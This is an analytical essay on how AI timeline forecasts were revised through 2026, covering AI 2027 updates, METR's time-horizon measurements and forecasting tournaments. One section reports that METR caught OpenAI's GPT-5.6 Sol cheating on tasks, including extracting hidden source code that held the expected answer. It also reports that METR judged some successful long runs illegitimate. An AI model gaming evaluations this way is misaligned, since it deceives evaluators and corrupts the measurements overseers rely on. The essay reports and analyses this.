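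Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had called the scenario a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A median of around 2030 puts the chance of an earlier arrival near or below one half, but that is far from ruling it out.

### April 2026: signals named in advance

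Kokotajlo's next revision is easier to judge because in December he listed the evidence that would change his mind and, for most of it, in which direction.

| Signal named in December 2025 | Position by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time horizons and other benchmarks keep their pace or speed up: earlier | The fast trend continued |
| AI revenue grows fourfold or more in 2026: earlier; twofold or less: later | Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year |
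| Reliable data on how much AI speeds up programming: either direction | No reliable trend yet |
| How AI's results improve with more working time, compared with people's: either direction | Not among the reasons given |

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Results for new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its measurements.

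This part of the revision followed the December list and went against Kokotajlo's expectations. He had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning, one kind of training, at the same pace. Revenue was also moving in the direction he had predicted, although only a quarter of the year had passed.

Kokotajlo also made a change that the list did not cover. In December he had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, meaning it could complete tasks of that length four times out of five. In April he cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new Anthropic model. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. If the doubling time stayed constant, that would take six months at his new estimate or nearly nine at his old one. The cut could therefore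 account for a third to a half of the 18-month shift in his median, or less if the doublings sped up.

He may have been right to lower the required horizon. In December he had openly wondered whether one month would be enough or a hundred years might be necessary, so three years was never a firm estimate. A model that proves more useful to programmers than its measured horizon suggests is a reason to lower the requirement. But the same model had already raised his estimate of how fast horizons were growing, so he counted the same evidence twice unless the model was more impressive than its score indicated.

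Kokotajlo had also predicted the direction of this revision. In December he wrote that private information pushed him towards earlier dates and that he expected his next update to go that way. His probabilities were coherent only if he thought a revision towards later dates would be less likely but larger.

Most of the April revision was a genuine update, because it responded to the faster trend and the revenue. Lowering the requirement was a judgement, and nobody outside the group could have said beforehand what would prompt it.

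### August 2026: new anchors and a new condition

In August the AI Futures Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier but it was somewhat more confident in them. It had been relying on time horizons alone, and now acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and assuming accelerating rather than steady growth could change the forecasts vastly. titotal had raised a similar objection the year before.

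The group therefore added two more ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo had already named both in December, so the group did not invent them to suit the occasion. In the discussion under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong copy of the April post, the authors said a solid uplift trend would be significantly better than time horizons.

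The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means that AI provides no help:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. Each of the other rows below changes one of these figures, using evidence he cites.

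| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (roughly his lower bound, from a METR study) | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's surveys, adjusted) | 15 | November 2027 |

The range of two and a half years matters because the group's added confidence came from agreement between methods. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave basically the same date "independently". But the same people chose the parameters for all three and had a lot of freedom in doing so. They assumed revenue would grow five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold, because they expected growth to slow. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months was partly a concession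 to the views of Lifland and another researcher.

They raise this problem themselves, in a note saying they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except for Lifland, who saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement therefore deserves much less weight than agreement between separate teams. In its favour, some corrections in the same update pushed towards later dates, such as accounting for the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can use a new method, which the group had been ignoring.

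The August update also settled what the group was forecasting by making all later forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group's earlier supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the authors had assumed no such delays.

That condition can make a large difference. Suppose the conditional median is the middle of 2028, but there is a one-in-four chance that governments or companies hold AI back for decades. The unconditional median is then the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 67%, which could be years later. Since the authors had not agreed on the condition before, nobody can convert the earlier medians exactly. They can fairly cite the condition if a future forecast fails because of a deliberate slowdown, but they can't use it to excuse forecasts they made before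 August. They also edited their supplementary materials to match and said so, but anyone who wants to check an old forecast still needs the earlier text.

The small change of date in August is a reasonable update based on better sources of evidence. The new condition is a clarification and provides no new evidence about AI. The claim of greater confidence is the weakest part.

### Grading the scenario

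The August update also used a comparison of *AI 2027* with actual events. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. If the scenario has a benchmark score rising 20 points in six months and the rise actually takes eight months, the pace is 75%.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the group estimated roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo worked with 75%. In the scenario, programming is automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years and happen in the middle of 2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028.

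The group changed what it was grading, so the rise from 65% is not clear evidence that AI sped up. It removed old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. Each change may be justified, but a fair comparison would apply August's rules to February's evidence.

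The February estimate depended on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall pace of about 65% when they averaged over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, both within the range the group reported in August. They said at the time that they thought the second method was a worse indicator. Without regrading, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from new data.

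A pace of 70–90% is still impressive for a scenario that many people dismissed as fiction, since most forecasts of this kind are too vague to grade. The qualitative record is mixed. The early 2026 section, about automating programming, held up well. The mid-2026 section has the Chinese government bringing its AI companies together in a single national effort, which the group counts as a miss. The scenario's largest quantitative error was about public attention to AI, but that error is only weak evidence about when AI will automate research.

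### November 2026: back to 2027

The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), returns to the year in the title of *AI 2027*. The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even in exchange for a team of the world's best. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to his comment quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecasters also give AI that could automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their medians for AGI around the end of 2027 or a little later.

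The main evidence was a report by METR, whose researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests (*前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来*, 2026). METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

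This was new evidence about the quantity that matters most in the group's models. In December, a lower estimate of the effect of automated research had moved the forecast for the superhuman coder two years later. METR had now found a stronger effect than the group expected. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. A result that surprising should lead a forecaster to make a large revision.

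The public evidence is thin for such a large revision. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the published report, including most of what METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether AI is driving the faster progress. The measurements also come from one company and mostly from tests with clear goals that a computer can check.

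AI may be improving more slowly at real work inside companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implies. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. But if progress has sped up on benchmarks and not in real research, the revisions to *AI 2027* have moved its dates too far.

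Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint: people who revised sharply after the report should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before. That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored the figure in October, but the August forecast came too early to use it. It is also sensible, within limits, to wait for an outside group to confirm a company's claims about its own product. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so someone can accept the report without reaching the authors' conclusion.

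The November revision is a genuine update, but outsiders can check only part of its basis, and the authors warned that they wrote it quickly and might have made modelling errors. The authors say in the subtitle that their timelines have shortened. The words "after all" in the full title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, are riskier because they could lead readers to forget the much later dates the authors gave in between.

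If AI does automate its own research in 2027, AI 2027 will deserve credit for the year it called most likely in April 2025, but not for the model behind that forecast, which contained a bug and ignored both diminishing returns and the compute that experiments need. The forecast could prove close because the model's errors cancelled, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 warming projection.

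## METR's time horizons: when the measuring instrument is revised

The AI Futures Project bases much of its forecasting on METR's time horizons, and METR has changed how it measures them more than once since introducing them in March 2025. A forecaster who reacts to a longer horizon may be responding to better AI, new test tasks or a different formula. The electric-car institute had the same problem when the vehicle registry found that it had not been counting leased cars.

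### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

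For each system, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is eight hours. If β is 1, the system has an 80% chance at a two-hour task and a 20% chance at a 32-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. If β is ⅔, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is only one hour.

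Both horizons come from the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve.

METR (2026) explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how long it can work on its own. The people whose completion times set the scale are more like new hires than staff who know the project. On tasks of roughly two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task.

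### The faster trend was already there in 2025

METR's March 2025 paper found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR wrote in the abstract that the trend might have sped up in 2024. It estimated the possible faster pace at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

Models released later in 2025 provide a test of both readings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Nine months of growth would have raised that to about 137 minutes at the slower pace, or to between 195 and 448 minutes at the faster pace. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on the original tasks. The prediction from the secondary reading was better, although the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included both predictions.

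METR raised the possibility of faster growth in advance but didn't predict it, because it didn't say how likely the faster trend was and kept a seven-month doubling time as its headline estimate. METR's descriptions of 2025 also differ. One of the paper's main authors wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas doubling every seven months would give only a 2.4-fold increase. A week later, METR described growth over 2025 as "consistent with historical trends", which is hard to reconcile with sixfold growth unless it meant the recent, faster trend.

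Some later coverage mistakes a more recent trend for the original one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Many forecasters now assume a rate close to that, but it was not the headline figure in 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, had to choose between the two trends in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,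 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours.

This was a genuine update, and Cotra left the old numbers on record. But the new measurement was a weak basis for any exact figure, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She wrote that she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

### How much of the acceleration comes from the new tasks?

At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) released a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and changed the software it uses to run the tests. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. METR (2025) had announced the previous November that it was building longer tasks and repairing old ones, because AI systems could already complete many of its existing tasks. So it had a reason for the revision that didn't depend on what the new trend would look like.

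The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the year in which the trend starts.

| Start of trend | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for 2019 borrows the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

Most of the apparent fall in doubling time between the top left figure and the bottom right one, from more than six months to under three, comes from starting the trend in 2024. In doublings per year, the pace rises from 1.9 to 4.1, but the later start already gives 3.4 on the original tasks. It therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase if we change the start date first, and all of it if we change the tasks first.

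Starting the trend later can reveal a real acceleration, but it can also exaggerate one if the start comes just after a slow period. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4o had one of about 5 minutes in May 2024, which is only half a doubling in fourteen months. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this slow period. Forecasters who choose 2024 only because it gives the fastest growth are selecting data to fit their conclusion. The best argument for starting in 2024 is METR's warning in March 2025, because it came before most of the models that support the faster trend.

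METR tested some models on both sets of tasks, which allows a direct comparison. The next table gives the doubling time implied by each model's horizon and Opus 4.5's.

| Growth up to Opus 4.5, starting from | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 172 days | 151 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 113 days | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

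The last row is almost the same for both sets. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes when METR tested it on the new tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's also rose, from 56 to 60. Most of the extra acceleration comes from the older models, whose horizons fell. GPT-4o's went from 9.2 minutes to about 5, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

These older models are hard to place on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. A small change in a weak model's success rate can therefore change its horizon by many minutes. For the same reason, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in 2024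 may reflect AI moving through this easier range.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, so the last row is the most trustworthy. It suggests that horizons really were doubling about every four months in 2025, and that the 89-day figure is partly a result of where METR now places the older models. But each row depends on only two models, and the interval for Opus 4.5 still extends about a factor of two in either direction.

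METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small share to the new software. It says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for choosing them. If so, the new trend measures something partly different from the old one. METR considers the new set better overall, and the old results remain available, so anyone can compare the two.

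### The March correction and other choices

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its formula had included a penalty for steep curves, which made all of them too flat. The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The fix cut recent horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

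The effect on the trend is much smaller. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the doubling time since GPT-4o would rise only from 93 days to 99, because a 20% drop is small compared with a 64-fold increase.

Other choices matter more for the latest models. METR (2026) examined these choices in a note on its modelling assumptions, mostly using Opus 4.6. That model's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

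- METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a better performance. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which pushes up its estimate for long tasks.
- Using only the tasks that METR has kept private, the horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of public tasks in AI research, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
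- Human times vary a lot. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably those whose length METR has overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25–40%, but METR is very unsure of the size.

Most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% horizon. METR thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of them.

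Critics had made the same complaint. *How to game the METR plot* objected that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which progress in 2025 took place. An author of METR's paper, replying under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, accepted that a time horizon uses data inefficiently. METR had wanted an interpretable measure and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

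*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at four months per doubling. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

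### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

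| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress.

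None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR said it did not consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement.

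The result of a forecast about time horizons depends on which rule is used. Cotra's central range for the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol had settled her forecast, the result would have been below this range under the standard rule and above it under either of the others. Someone who looks at all three numbers and then chooses the rule that favours their forecast is reinterpreting the forecast after the fact.

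Of the three figures, only 11.3 hours could settle an earlier forecast, because it uses the standard rule METR had before the test. Even that figure would settle it badly. METR could still adopt a better rule, but it would then need to apply it to earlier models, because cheating affects them too. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

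METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to judge one doubtful measurement. But anyone who now prefers the 11.3-hour estimate because it fits the trend can't also use it as evidence for the trend.

### Longer tasks and real work

METR had already reported in its *Progress Report (2026)* that the new tasks were "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still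 growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks partly address the criticism that METR had measured only work a computer can check. They also make it harder to extend the old trend, because a longer horizon on a set with more open-ended tasks isn't equivalent to a longer horizon on the old set.

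Anthropic's own index of test scores gives a partial cross-check. METR found that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. The index therefore has the same start-date problem as the time horizon. It also mostly measures tasks that are easy to check. And it can't confirm the acceleration in METR's trend, which began more than a year before the one in the index.

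Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. We can use METR's formula to convert these success rates into rough time horizons if we assign all tasks in a group the same length, near the middle of the group's range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
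| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moves. Most of the improvement came on long tasks, which flattened the curve. Two groups of tasks provide very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of that data. But the October figure matches the roughly 16 minutes Naam calculates from OpenAI's fuller data.

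Naam bases his argument that real progress is slow on the 80% horizon. He finds that extrapolations of METR's results put this horizon 33 times too high for OpenAI's research tasks and 41 times too high for Google's. METR had warned that AI does worse on messy work than on METR's own tasks, but gaps this large mean that a benchmark horizon doesn't reliably describe what AI can do in a company. Naam's case for slow growth is weaker, because the same records show fairly rapid growth in the 50% horizon. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in both horizons.

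## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys: what the resolved AI questions show

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of the argument over scoring rules because the organisers fix the question and the deadline before anyone answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Over four months they discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers, with rewards for accuracy and for good explanations. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

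By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities that participants gave to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
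| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. An outcome with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

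The four results together are stronger evidence. If each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All four of the superforecasters' figures are 20.1% or lower, and all four of the experts' are 43.5% or lower. If the questions were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 600 times for the superforecasters and once in 28 for the experts. But better language models probably raised several of these scores at once. If the four results were a single surprise, the chances would be about 20% for the superforecasters and 44% for the experts. The real chances are somewhere between these extremes, so the superforecasters' probabilities for fast AI progress were probably too low, while the evidence that the experts' were too low is weak.

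The tail-count test must also include unlikely outcomes that did not happen. Many of the 38 questions concerned such outcomes, which is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On the AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the forecasts, because scores rose by more than people expected.

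But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The AI results therefore don't show that forecasters underestimate new technology in general.

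The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, but their higher figure may have come from optimism as much as knowledge.

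Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected more gradual progress, had also recorded forecasts of this event by early 2022. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. He deserves credit for this forecast because, unlike his general argument against Cotra's model, it had a date and a probability. But a factor of two is modest evidence, and he had not said that gold by 2025 was more likely than not.

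### Did forecasters underestimate 2025?

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey that tests the claim that experts always underestimate AI. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 respondents, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

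| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
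| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high on two measures, almost exact on two and too low on three. These forecasters did not always underestimate AI, but their larger errors about AI itself were underestimates.

The overestimate on SWE-bench may partly reflect faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had limited the scores, because other analyses suggested that only 5–10% of the problems had errors. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tests would have failed even a system that solved every problem correctly, the highest possible score was about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

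The revenue forecast also started from too low a figure. The survey used $4.7 billion, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, and it grew to about 4.8 times the corrected one. The low starting figure accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall if it is corrected before the growth rate, and about 56% if it is corrected after. The forecasters still underestimated growth, but by less than they appeared to before the correction.

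The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. They gave a 40% chance to the same rise for persuasion, but nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Fixing a question in advance is therefore of limited help when it depends on a measure that the company can remove.

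These results don't show that forecasters learned from the 2022 tournament. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were a different and probably more enthusiastic group. They also forecast only one year ahead and could already see how fast many of the scores were rising.

Accuracy on the short-term questions is also a poor guide to whose long-term views to trust. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the tournament, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away.

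### What forecasters did after their misses

That difference affects how people should respond to a miss. In 2022 Lifland moved his median for AGI from about 2060 to 2050, after underestimating progress on two benchmarks. Someone who treats benchmarks as a good guide to AGI should move the date after such a miss, but someone who had already said they were a poor guide could reasonably keep it. Lifland gave his earlier median from memory, so the direction of his revision is more reliable than its size.

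In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a better test, in which a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answers questions every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate genuine updating from noise.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's best-known forecast, a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Despite its title, the paper gives no earlier answers to the same question, so we cannot yet tell from these dates whether the panel's forecast has changed.

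The dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts put a 50% chance on it happening before 2050 and 75% before 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%), so the overall median would be around 2057.

The superforecasters' 2047 is 13 years earlier than the 2060 that superforecasters gave for "advanced AI" in the 2022 tournament, but the gap doesn't reliably measure how far their forecasts moved, because the questions differ. The 2022 question required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and to meet three other specific criteria. The 2026 definition covers whole occupations and looks harder to meet, which would make the true shift larger than 13 years, though the condition makes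 it smaller. The panel of superforecasters may also have changed.

The institute did repeat a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is one of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This comparison passes the same-question test. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose almost twice as much.

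The rise was small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. Because people moved in both directions, some of the individual changes are probably noise. The institute's summary doesn't give reasons for the shift, so we can't attribute the rise to any particular missed forecast.

The same survey asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a longest measured horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original long-run trend. A doubling time of four months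 would have given about 6.4 hours. The median expert evidently did not assume that the faster recent trend would continue, although METR had reported it in January.

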